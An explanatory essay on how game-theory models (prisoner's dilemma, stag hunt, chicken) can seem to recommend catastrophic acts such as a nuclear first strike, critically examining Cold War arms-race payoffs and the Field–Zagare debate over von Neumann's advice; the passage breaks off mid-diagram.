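# Game models that recommend catastrophic actions: how they go wrong and how to test them

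## How a game model can recommend a catastrophe

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked for the Air Force, soon took up the theory because of its possible uses in global nuclear strategy. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed a puzzle as part of RAND's work, and the Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker then retold it as a story about two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

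Analysts have since used a handful of very small models, including that one, to study arms races, crises between armed states and, lately, the competition to build powerful AI systems. In some of these models, the correct solution is for each side to attack, or race without restraint, even though both would prefer that neither did. Early in the Cold War, some strategists used similar reasoning to argue for a nuclear first strike. How much weight such a result deserves depends mostly on the assumptions the analyst built into the model.

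### What goes into a game, and how to solve one

To build a game model, an analyst first identifies the players, the decision-makers whose choices affect one another. A player can be a person, a company, a state or anything else that has preferences and acts on them. The analyst then lists each player's available moves, and the analysis excludes any move not on the list. Next, the analyst sets the order of play and what each player knows when its turn comes. The order depends more on what players know than on when they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms that fix their marketing plans months apart but in effect move simultaneously, because neither can find out what the other decided. The analyst also decides how long play lasts (one round, a known number of rounds or an open-ended series) and assigns each player a payoff for every possible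 outcome.

Payoffs in a game model often show only the order in which a player prefers the outcomes. In that case, payoffs of 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 mean the same thing as 3, 2 and 1, and the larger gaps between them don't indicate stronger preferences.

Solving a game means working out which outcome or outcomes it leads to, given some assumptions about how the players reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes this as the whole objective of the theory. Each player chooses a strategy, which is a plan that covers every situation the player could face.

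Suppose state A can seize a disputed island or leave it alone. State B sees A's choice, and if A seizes the island, B can yield or retaliate with a war that ruins them both. A ranks taking the island unopposed first (3), the status quo second (2) and war last (1). B ranks the status quo first (3), losing the island second (2) and war last (1). Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B's plan: yield if A seizes | B's plan: retaliate if A seizes |
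|---|---|---|
| **A leaves the island alone** | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **A seizes the island** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A dominant strategy is one that is best for a player whatever the others do. Yielding is weakly dominant for B because it ties with retaliation if A stays at home and gives B a higher payoff, 2 rather than 1, if A seizes the island. A has no dominant strategy, since seizing the island is better than staying at home if B yields but worse if B retaliates.

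A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. This game has two. In one, A seizes the island and B yields. In the other, A leaves the island alone because B plans to retaliate, and the plan doesn't reduce B's payoff because B never has to carry it out.

The peaceful equilibrium depends on an empty threat. If A seized the island, B would get 2 by yielding and 1 by carrying out its threat, so B would yield. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every threat or promise would be worth carrying out if the occasion arose. We can find it by working backwards from the last move. B would yield, and A can foresee that, so A seizes the island. In *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, a survey of models in international relations, Zagare and Slantchev call subgame perfection the accepted standard of rational play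 when players move in sequence and all know the payoffs. The table alone could not show which equilibrium meets this standard, because it leaves out what each player sees before moving.

### Five games from one table

Most of the models that matter for war and racing are even smaller. Two players each choose once between holding back and attacking, without seeing the other's choice. In an arms or technology race, attacking means racing.

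| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | R, R | S, T |
| **You attack** | T, S | P, P |

A player's payoff is T (temptation) for attacking alone, R (reward) for mutual restraint, P (punishment) for mutual attack, and S (sucker) for holding back alone. To choose a move, the player compares T with R if the other side is going to hold back, and P with S if it is going to attack.

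Now hand out the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, with 4 the best, and change only who gets which.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Dominant move | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Attack | Both attack |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | None | Both hold back; both attack |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | None | One attacks while the other holds back (two versions) |
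| Deadlock | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Attack | Both attack |
| Harmony | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Hold back | Both hold back |

In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking gives a player 4 instead of 3 if the other player holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma notes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work. The players don't have to be selfish either. The encyclopedia's general entry on game theory describes a prisoner's dilemma between two saints who each want to feed the hungry children of a different city.

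Swapping T and R gives the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post. Attacking is now the best response only if the other player attacks. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both players, but mutual attack is also an equilibrium, and predicting which one they will reach is a separate and difficult problem.

Swapping P and S instead turns the dilemma into chicken. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes chicken as the prisoner's dilemma with the last two outcomes reversed. In the story, two drivers head straight at each other. The first to swerve loses face, and a collision may kill both. Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, which gives two equilibria. There is also a third, in which both players randomise, and finding it requires measured values rather than ranks. Suppose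 the numbers in the table are such values, and q is the probability that the other side attacks. Attacking then yields 4(1 − q) + q on average, and holding back yields 3(1 − q) + 2q. A player will randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at q = ½, so both attack together one time in four. If the collision is far worse, with P at −100, the ranking stays the same but q drops to 1 in 103, and both attack together about once in 10,600 plays.

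Swapping R and P turns the prisoner's dilemma into deadlock. Both sides race in either game, so the two look the same from the outside, but in deadlock both prefer the race to mutual restraint, so a treaty would not help. In harmony, restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) treats the structure of payoffs as one of the main factors that decide whether states with no authority above them cooperate or fight. Study notes on that article, adambrown.info's *Oye explaining cooperation under anarchy*, class deadlock and harmony as games to which the idea of cooperation does not apply.

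An observer who sees two rivals racing can't tell from that alone whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, or deadlock. The remedies differ. Enforcement might help with a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance might be enough for a stag hunt. Bruns (2018) systematically traces how swaps in how the players rank the outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and then into a game with no conflict.

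### From an equilibrium to an attack

The argument that leads from a table like these to a catastrophic act usually has four steps:

1. The situation is this game.
2. This game has this equilibrium.
3. Rational players will reach the equilibrium.
4. So we should act first, or race.

The opening claim, that the situation is this game, is empirical, so mathematics alone cannot establish it. *The roles of stories in applying game theory* (Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer, 2008) examines in detail how a standard textbook turned Rousseau's stag hunt into a table. The textbook claimed only to fill in a few details, but it reduced the party to two hunters and made them choose simultaneously. It also left out ethics, reputation and any later hunts at which the others might punish a deserter. Such simplifications can be fair if the players see their situation that way, but Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer note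 that the omitted aspects may considerably influence the solution.

When the players are governments instead of hunters, each of those edits becomes a question of fact, such as whether either side ranks a mutual nuclear exchange (P) above suffering a strike alone (S). Ranking P above S rules out chicken, and the reverse ranking rules out the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, payoffs should rest on sound empirical evidence. People who use a famous game often skip that step. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international problems they are supposed to explain.

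Finding the equilibrium is mathematics, but the analyst still has to choose a definition of "solution", and a valid derivation can give advice that people would reject. The economist Reinhard Selten, who introduced subgame perfection, imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns and a possible local competitor in each. Reasoning backwards from the last town leads to the conclusion that the store should never start a price war, because a price war always costs more than sharing the market. Selten accepted the logic but said he would fight the early entrants anyway to scare off the rest, and he had met nobody who said they would do otherwise. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer use the case to argue that the choice of solution concept has to be based on knowledge of the particular situation.

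Rational players in a prisoner's dilemma will reach the equilibrium if they know their own payoffs and act on them. In other games, this is much less certain. A Nash equilibrium requires players to have correct beliefs about what the others will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) stresses that common knowledge of rationality (everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) does not guarantee those beliefs. In a game of chicken, for example, two drivers may each be convinced that the other will swerve. Each then acts rationally by driving straight, and they collide. The collision is not an equilibrium, so rational players can end up in a catastrophe that is not a solution of the game, and may not reach any of the outcomes that are.

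Practice can bring players to an equilibrium, but governments deciding on nuclear war would have no practice rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in laboratory versions of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, people tend to cooperate at first and learn to defect only after some rounds.

The leap to "so we should act first" is the weakest part. An equilibrium describes what all the players do; it contains no advice about hurrying. In the one-round table there is no "first", since both move at once. Put in an order of moves and let the second player see what the first has done, and the advantage of going first depends entirely on the game:

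- In the prisoner's dilemma the first player attacks, the second attacks back, and each gets 2, exactly as before. In deadlock each gets 3, again as before.
- In the stag hunt the first player should hold back. The second will then hold back too, and both get 4. Attacking first would bring an attack in return and a payoff of 2.
- In harmony the first player also holds back and gets 4.
- In chicken attacking first does pay. The second player, faced with an attack, prefers 2 to 1 and yields, and the first collects 4.

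Only one of the five games rewards an early attack, and only if the victim sees it coming and can still give way. To recommend striking first in any of the others, an analyst has to go beyond the table and assume that an early attack changes what the other side can do, for instance by destroying its weapons, and that this gain outweighs the disadvantages of starting the fight.

Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government relies on that premise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, two people who might cheat each other come to fear each other, each sees that the safest course is to kill the other at the first opportunity, and each knows that the other sees it too. A small doubt is enough to start this. The reasoning depends on the victim being dead and so unable to hit back. If the victim would survive and strike back just as hard, a person who expected a fight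 anyway would gain nothing by starting it early.

### Two kinds of early attack, two kinds of mistake

Hobbes's frightened neighbours are considering a pre-emptive attack, one made because the other side is believed to be about to attack. A government that launches on reports that enemy missiles are being readied is acting pre-emptively. A preventive attack is made because the attacker expects the other side to be stronger later. For example, a government might bomb a rival's weapons laboratory because it fears the balance of power in ten years' time, even if the rival has no plan to attack anyone.

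Pre-emptive and preventive attacks need different models and different evidence. For pre-emption, the model must include an advantage in striking first, and the attacker must be right that the enemy is about to attack. Suppose that in a stag hunt, the side that strikes first in a war gets 2.5 and the other gets 1.5, instead of 2 each. A player who expects restraint still does better by holding back, getting 4 instead of 3, but a player who is sure an attack is coming now has a reason to strike first. A preventive attack needs a model with a later period in which the players' strengths have changed. None of the five tables has one, and neither does a one-round prisoner's dilemma, so it leaves out the motive for preventive war.

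That is a mistake in choosing a game. Analysts also make mistakes in solving one. A common one is to think the two prisoners would be fine if they could talk, when a prisoner who trusts the other's promise to keep quiet still does best by breaking their agreement. Another is to believe an empty threat, as A would if it stayed off the island for fear that B would go to war. A second analyst can catch errors like these by solving the game again.

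Checks of that sort do not catch mistakes in choosing the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma discusses a version with a third move, staying out, which gives both players a payoff between P and R, such as 2.5. Attacking is then no longer dominant, and mutual attack is no longer an equilibrium, because either side can raise its payoff from 2 to 2.5 by staying out. If the real players could also stay out, an analyst who proved that both must attack left out an option but made no error in the proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a model's prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory, the formal game or the story that connects the game to the world, and the failure alone does not show which.

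The same standard applies to people who dislike a grim result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that anyone who escapes a prisoner's dilemma by supposing that the players care about each other after all has changed the payoffs without saying so, and is now analyzing a different game. If good evidence puts T above R and P above S, and the players have no other moves and no second round, attacking is dominant. Getting a different outcome would require changing the situation itself, for example with inspections, or with penalties that make attacking alone less attractive than mutual restraint.

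## Payoffs: was the nuclear arms race a prisoner's dilemma?

An analyst who treats a nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma has to assume that each side would rather arm alone than have both sides disarm (T > R). If neither side has that preference, the game is a stag hunt.

According to Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), nuclear security was the first concrete problem that game theorists thought the prisoner's dilemma fitted, and by the end of the 1960s they were also using it to analyse arms control. Kirby's *SDI and the Prisoner's Dilemma* later applied it to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence research programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. The psychologist Morton Deutsch used it to explain the race for the hydrogen bomb, which he attributed to the fear of falling behind and the temptation to get ahead.

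Deutsch's two motives match the two comparisons a player makes. Fear of falling behind means preferring to arm if the other side arms (P above S). The temptation to get ahead means preferring to arm even if the other side disarms (T above R). Fear is also present in the stag hunt, so evidence that a government was afraid doesn't show that it was in a prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) recounts the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe. Both camps were arguing about the size of S, and neither had to say whether it would rather own the only hydrogen bomb (T) or have nobody build one (R).

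Jervis found a much older case in the British archives, a 1903 army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. He never considered that neither country might build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. By Nicholson's own account, no railways would have been better for Britain than two (R above P). But he didn't compare having no railways with having only a British one, which is the comparison that distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

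### Arming without wanting to be ahead

A state can arm heavily without wanting superiority. Jervis explains this with the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

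Jervis gives such a state the preferences of a stag hunt player, with mutual disarmament as its first choice. The state arms only because it doubts the others. They may misunderstand the situation, or they may doubt the state in turn. A government also can't bind its successors, so even a rival that is sincerely peaceful today might not be in ten years. (How much doubt it takes to tip the players into arming depends on the exact payoffs, which a later section works through.)

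He doesn't claim that international politics simply is a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma states have offensive reasons to arm as well as defensive ones. His claim is that when play goes on indefinitely, the two games can be analysed in similar terms, because each state would give up the power to cheat if the others lost it too. What matters then is how large the payoffs are, and several things can change them:

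- A state that can survive being cheated has less to fear from S, and can wait to see what the other side does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, on its island, could afford to ignore minor upheavals on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and couldn't.
- T is small if a state can't turn its extra weapons into territory or influence, or if using them would unite other countries against it. Bismarck had trouble getting other powers to help him preserve the peace after 1871 because they remembered his earlier wars.
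- A costlier war (a lower P) encourages restraint, but only up to a point. If mutual attack becomes worse than giving in, the game turns into chicken, and each side has a reason to threaten disaster in order to make the other back down.

Weapons matter too. Jervis asks whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and whether the weapons used for each look different.

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
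|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Missiles on submarines were his main example of weapons that could get the two sides out of the dilemma. They are little use for destroying the other side's submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without creating a military need for the other to respond. But he noted that if leaders believe the side with more missiles will win political contests, the numbers matter again, even though that belief has no military basis.

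Beliefs about payoffs can be badly wrong. Before 1914, most European decision makers thought that attackers had a great advantage and that losses in the next war would be small, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis places the Europe of that time near the doubly dangerous corner of the table because of its leaders' beliefs, though he thinks it belonged in the doubly stable corner given its actual weapons.

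### The perceptual dilemma

To find out how the superpowers ranked the outcomes, Scott Plous, a psychologist at Stanford University, surveyed the United States Senate and a group standing in for Soviet political elites, and reviewed political declarations from both countries. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he concluded that the arms race might fit what he called a perceptual dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, each side prefers mutual disarmament to any other outcome but believes that the other side would most like to arm alone. The two sides therefore see different payoff tables, and each table is wrong about the other side's preferences.

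Ranks from 4 (best) to 1 show how this works. The believed ranking here is that of a prisoner's dilemma.

| Outcome for the side doing the ranking | How each side really ranks it | How its rival believes it ranks it |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 4 | 3 |
| It alone arms | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It alone disarms | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the two sides are A and B. From the right-hand column, A concludes that B will arm whatever A does. A would then get 2 for arming and 1 for disarming, so A arms. B reasons the same way about A. Both get 2 when they could have had 4, and each sees the other arm, as it expected. Talking won't easily help, because A would also expect a promise to disarm from a rival that hoped to be the only one armed.

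If A were right about B, arming would be the correct response. When a state with stag hunt preferences faces a rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences, the only equilibrium is for both to arm. A perceptual dilemma and a real conflict with one ambitious state can therefore look identical to A. They differ in whether B actually prefers arming alone to mutual restraint.

Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested the idea in the laboratory. Subjects played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against one of two strategies. Status Quo answered each move in kind from the start, while Disarmament Initiatives did so only after a period of unconditional cooperation. Status Quo kept behaviour, attitudes and emotions competitive in both games. Disarmament Initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's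 dilemma.

A player that arms because it expects its rival to arm learns nothing new when the rival arms in reply. Several rounds of unprompted restraint do give it new information. If it comes to expect restraint, it does better by disarming, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player that expects restraint does better by arming and exploiting the other side.

This supports gestures of restraint if an arms race is a perceptual dilemma, but it can't show that the nuclear race was one, because Plous chose the payoffs in his laboratory. Real gestures are also harder to interpret than laboratory ones. When Mikhail Gorbachev made arms-control proposals in the 1980s, an American government assessment judged that Moscow was, for the moment, mainly playing a political game to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative and Reagan's arms build-up (U.S. Department of State, *Foreign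 Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*). Plous returned to the choice between the two models in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### Did either side want to be ahead?

The survey evidence may be unreliable because a senator would find it awkward to tell a researcher that he wanted the Soviet Union to disarm while America kept its bombs. Public declarations are even weaker evidence, since a government that wants superiority has good reason to advocate disarmament in public.

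In one case, historians can check what officials said against government files. By May 1955 American and Soviet negotiators were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) used declassified American documents to argue that the United States didn't favour an agreement at the time. On his reading the game was deadlock, in which a player prefers the race to mutual restraint. One of his documents was a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense to the president. Officials refused to declassify much of it in 1982 and released it in full only in 1989, so part of the record of US preferences in the 1950s was still secret when Plous published his survey.

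Senators, or stand-ins for Soviet politicians, may also be the wrong people to ask. Evangelista stresses that coalitions inside a government can press for arms whatever the country as a whole would prefer. The best Soviet evidence comes from interviews with former defence officials. A Pentagon contractor used them in a 1995 study, and Burr and Savranskaya published them in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). According to the study, the defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, and its officials opposed cuts in missiles to protect jobs. When an industry chief, Dmitri Ustinov, became defence minister, one general felt that the enemy had taken over the armed forces. If that account is right, a survey of Soviet politicians would reveal little about why the country built so many missiles.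 Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that industry had that much influence.

The same interviews are good evidence that the Soviet Union wanted superiority, especially in the number of its long-range missiles. The officials said they wanted it out of fear, because they thought the United States was trying to stay ahead, and virtually all of them said they had believed it was preparing a first strike. But former officers might well prefer to remember their motives as defensive, and Burr and Savranskaya note that the passage of time and selective recall make such interviews less reliable.

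Even if the fear was sincere, we can't infer the ranking from it. Suppose the United States had offered to disarm, with inspections good enough to prove it. A Soviet leader whose fear then disappeared would rank mutual disarmament (R) first. One who could feel safe only with more missiles than the Americans would still rank T above R, and the two countries could not both be satisfied, however defensive his reasons. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) describes this as a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for security but can't both have it. Reassurance could end an ordinary security dilemma but not a deep one.

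The answer also seems to have changed over time. Jervis finds it hard to imagine any reasonable American effort that would have persuaded Stalin to do without nuclear weapons, and he thinks a search for security does not easily explain Stalin's approval of North Korea's attack on South Korea. American leaders in those years officially aimed to reduce Soviet power. Jervis thinks that after the mid-1960s, once the Soviet Union could retaliate against any attack, leaders on both sides feared being behind more than they hoped to gain from being ahead. Some American commanders still wanted the ability to coerce Moscow, but most civilians who favoured superiority wanted it as insurance, to strengthen deterrence or to quiet critics at home.

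Some American analysts reject the idea that fear drives rivals at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a defence think tank, disputed the "action-reaction" account of the Cold War, in which the Soviet Union would have stopped building if the United States had. The institute (2026) later argued that America's rivals arm mainly because they have hostile political goals, and that they use arms control to gain an advantage. A state that showed restraint towards such a rival would get the sucker's payoff. But a frightened state would also build weapons and bargain hard, so the argument needs evidence about the rival's goals. Stalin's record provides some of that evidence, but the record after the mid-1960s supports the institute's case much less.

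So Plous's ranking is most plausible for the later Cold War. In the first decade, at least one side's preferences seem to fit deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma better. That is enough to prevent mutual disarmament, because a player whose dominant strategy is to arm will do so whatever the other prefers.

### Three ways to get the payoffs wrong

Analysts can get a state's payoffs wrong if they infer its preferences from behaviour that fear would also explain. Soviet officials studied satellite photographs of American missile silos and saw that they were close together and poorly protected. Missiles like that might not survive an attack, so the high command concluded that the Americans meant to fire them first. Some Western analysts made a similar inference from a Soviet military journal. Lebow and Stein say these analysts misused professional discussions of what the Soviet army might do in a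 war as proof that it intended to start one. As Jervis points out, if behaviour alone could reveal a state's motives, governments would presumably notice when they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it.

An analyst can learn more from cases where a frightened state and an ambitious one would choose differently, such as an offer of safety that brings no advantage over the rival. If a state turns down such an offer, T is probably above R, whether the state is ambitious or cannot feel safe without a lead. Accepting an agreement that holds both sides to equal forces, as the superpowers eventually became willing to do, counts against a preference for arming alone.

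In the usual story of the two prisoners, each cares only about the length of his own sentence. Amadae imagines a captured commando in the same cell who stays silent for the sake of his partner, his country and his honour, and she argues that game theory cannot account for such motives. A game theorist would probably reply that the commando's payoffs should include his honour. Either way, an analyst who assumes that real people care only about their prison sentences may be leaving out the motives that decide their choice.

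Suppose the prisoner's dilemma numbers (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1) are measured values, and both leaders feel a revulsion worth 1.5 at attacking a country that has held back. T falls to 2.5, below R, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If they feel the same revulsion even when striking a country that is also attacking, P falls to 0.5, below S, and holding back becomes the dominant strategy. An analyst who wanted a peaceful answer could easily invent the revulsion figure, so it needs evidence just as T does.

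There is some evidence of how Soviet leaders saw the payoffs of nuclear war. In 1972 they attended an exercise in which an American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to push a button and asked whether this was definitely an exercise. A 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study had found that Moscow couldn't win a nuclear war even if it struck first. This evidence is about the payoff from using nuclear weapons, and we can infer much less from it about the payoff from building more of them. An analyst who uses the same T for "arm alone" and "attack alone" will treat a plausible preference for a bigger arsenal as a preference for war.

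It is a mistake to assume that a rival sees us as we see ourselves. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson about the treaty that created NATO. They agreed that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear it, and Acheson quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. He knew that the alliance was defensive and supposed that Moscow must know it too. Jervis uses the exchange to show that if we assume the other side knows we are harmless, we will take its objections, and any weapons it builds in response, as proof that it is hostile.

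Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to think that Hitler had limited grievances and would settle down once they addressed them, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War. In effect, they assumed he had the payoffs of a stag hunt. Jervis thinks their policy was well designed for a Germany that wanted to keep the peace, but that it helped to destroy Europe when they used it with Hitler's Germany.

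## Order of moves: the case for a nuclear first strike

Two analysts can agree on every payoff and still disagree about whether to strike first, because they may assume a different order of moves or different options for a country after it is attacked. Both issues come up in the argument over John von Neumann, a co-founder of game theory, who wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union.

### What von Neumann recommended

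The main source, Blair's (1957) *Life* magazine obituary *Passing of a Great Mind*, reported that after the Second World War von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had any. He thought that the world had grown too small for nations to run their affairs independently, that world government was inevitable, and that it could never come about while Soviet communism dominated half the globe.

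By Blair's account, von Neumann said in 1950: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" If the answer was five o'clock, he asked why not one o'clock. Blair published the remark in 1957, after von Neumann's death, and doesn't say who heard it or where. A reviewer in American Heritage mistakenly wrote that *Life* had quoted it in 1950. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* more carefully says that von Neumann "reportedly" made the remark in 1950. Its wording of the quote is slightly different, perhaps because the article is a translation from German. It is safest to describe the quote as a remark that Blair attributed to von Neumann and dated to 1950.

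The date is plausible. That year Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested that the United States consider a war of aggression for the sake of peace. Time's *Background For War* reported that the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson over a proposal of his own.

*Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Alexander Field, 2014) quotes a 1951 letter from von Neumann to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission. Von Neumann expected the conflict to end in a "total" armed collision and concluded that the United States had to arm as fast as possible. This advice doesn't mention attacking first. Near the end of his life, he told the philosopher Hilary Putnam that a nuclear war was certain and that everyone would die from it. If he believed that, he could hardly have expected a first strike to succeed, so he may have changed his mind once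 hydrogen bombs existed. But he was also dying of cancer and suffering from spells of deep melancholy.

Von Neumann's advice was preventive in the sense given earlier, since he wanted to attack before the Soviet Union grew stronger. Nothing in this record shows that he got it from a game. In *Explaining the Long Peace*, the political scientist Frank Zagare (2018) quotes William Poundstone, who wrote about von Neumann in *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1992). Poundstone thought it unlikely that von Neumann or anyone else around 1950 explicitly saw the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Flood and Dresher had only just come up with the puzzle. If von Neumann pictured a game, Poundstone thought it was more likely a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

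That would have been a strange model of nuclear war. If the two sides are in the same position and their payoffs always add up to zero, mutual restraint and mutual attack must both be worth zero to each side. Attacking is then dominant as long as attacking alone is worth more than zero, but only because the analyst has assumed that nuclear war is no worse for the two countries than peace.

### Peace as evidence against the theory

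Field nevertheless says von Neumann indisputably saw the confrontation as a prisoner's dilemma. Poundstone's doubts make that claim hard to defend, but most of Field's argument doesn't depend on it, because the argument is about what would follow if the confrontation was a prisoner's dilemma.

Field's players are rational and self-regarding: they pursue their own material interests and prefer life to death. Each can attack now or wait. Field thinks the game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as a strike has some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to retaliate. The players may get to play only once, because a nuclear war would end the game, and attacking is then the dominant strategy. But the United States and the Soviet Union had four decades to attack, and neither did. Field concludes that real people are not purely self-regarding, and that most of us have evolved inhibitions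 against striking first.

Field thinks retaliation also requires players who are not purely self-regarding. He imagines an American submarine commander after a Soviet strike has wiped out New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. The commander receives an order to launch missiles that will kill thirty million people. Firing them would save nobody, and there will be no later round where a reputation for toughness could help. A rational, self-regarding commander would not fire. If Soviet leaders know this, they have no reason to fear the American threat. He concludes that deterrence works "because we are human, not because we are entirely rational".

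Some of his evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in which people often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Some comes from war games that the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling ran for American officials and strategists in September 1961. Neither team would use nuclear weapons, however hard Schelling provoked them.

Zagare objects that this definition of a rational player is much narrower than the usual one. Some rational people in the 1950s wanted to attack the Soviet Union, and others, including President Eisenhower, didn't. Field defends the definition by arguing that if payoffs can include anything a person might care about, no behaviour could count against the theory. He has a point, but his own test has a similar weakness. He derives the prediction of war from a set of payoffs, a list of moves and an assumption about people, so the absence of war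 shows only that at least one of the three is wrong, and Zagare thinks it was the list of moves.

### Does it pay to go first?

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma table, both sides move at once, so neither can go first or retaliate. Zagare therefore argues that von Neumann's advice to strike first can't follow from that game.

It also doesn't follow when the players take turns. If A moves first and B sees A's move, B's plan must include a reply to each of A's possible moves, which gives B four plans. The table shows these plans for the prisoner's dilemma and for chicken, with A's payoff first. One asterisk marks a Nash equilibrium, and two mark one that is also subgame perfect.

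| | B always holds back | B always attacks | B copies A | B does the opposite of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma: A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma: A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 ** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Chicken: A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 * | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Chicken: A attacks** | 4, 2 * | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 ** |

Going first gains A nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken it gives A a payoff of 4, because B gives way to avoid the worst outcome. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which A holds back because B plans to attack no matter what, but B's threat is empty because B would do better to give way if A attacked first.

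Zagare concludes that if von Neumann was a good game theorist and had any game in mind, it was probably chicken. This is guesswork, and Zagare thinks it unlikely that von Neumann derived his prediction of war from an explicit model. Field had already rejected chicken, arguing that von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union, not to frighten it into backing down. But a game is chicken because of how the players rank the outcomes, and a player can attack without making a threat first.

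Field's submarine commander also fits chicken better than the prisoner's dilemma, because he would rather lose than fight back (S above P), while a player in a prisoner's dilemma prefers to fight back once attacked (P above S). Field therefore needs one ranking to make attack dominant and the opposite ranking to make retaliation irrational. Zagare makes this point in his reply, and it is his most damaging one.

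Field could answer that the two decisions are different. A first strike might destroy some of the enemy's missiles on the ground, whereas retaliating after they have landed saves nobody. A self-regarding leader could then have good reason to attack at the start and no reason to retaliate later. That seems partly right, but a model of it would need separate payoffs for the two decisions, and the prisoner's dilemma has only one payoff for a war.

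### Adding a chance to retaliate

Zagare then gives the victim a chance to hit back, while keeping the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. He and Marc Kilgour call the result the generalized mutual deterrence game. Both states first choose whether to wait or attack, without seeing each other's choice. If only one attacks, the other can then yield or retaliate. In the payoffs below, A's come first and B's second.

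```
First move: A and B choose without seeing each other's choice
|
|-- Both wait ................................ Status quo (3, 3)
|
|-- Both attack .............................. War        (2, 2)
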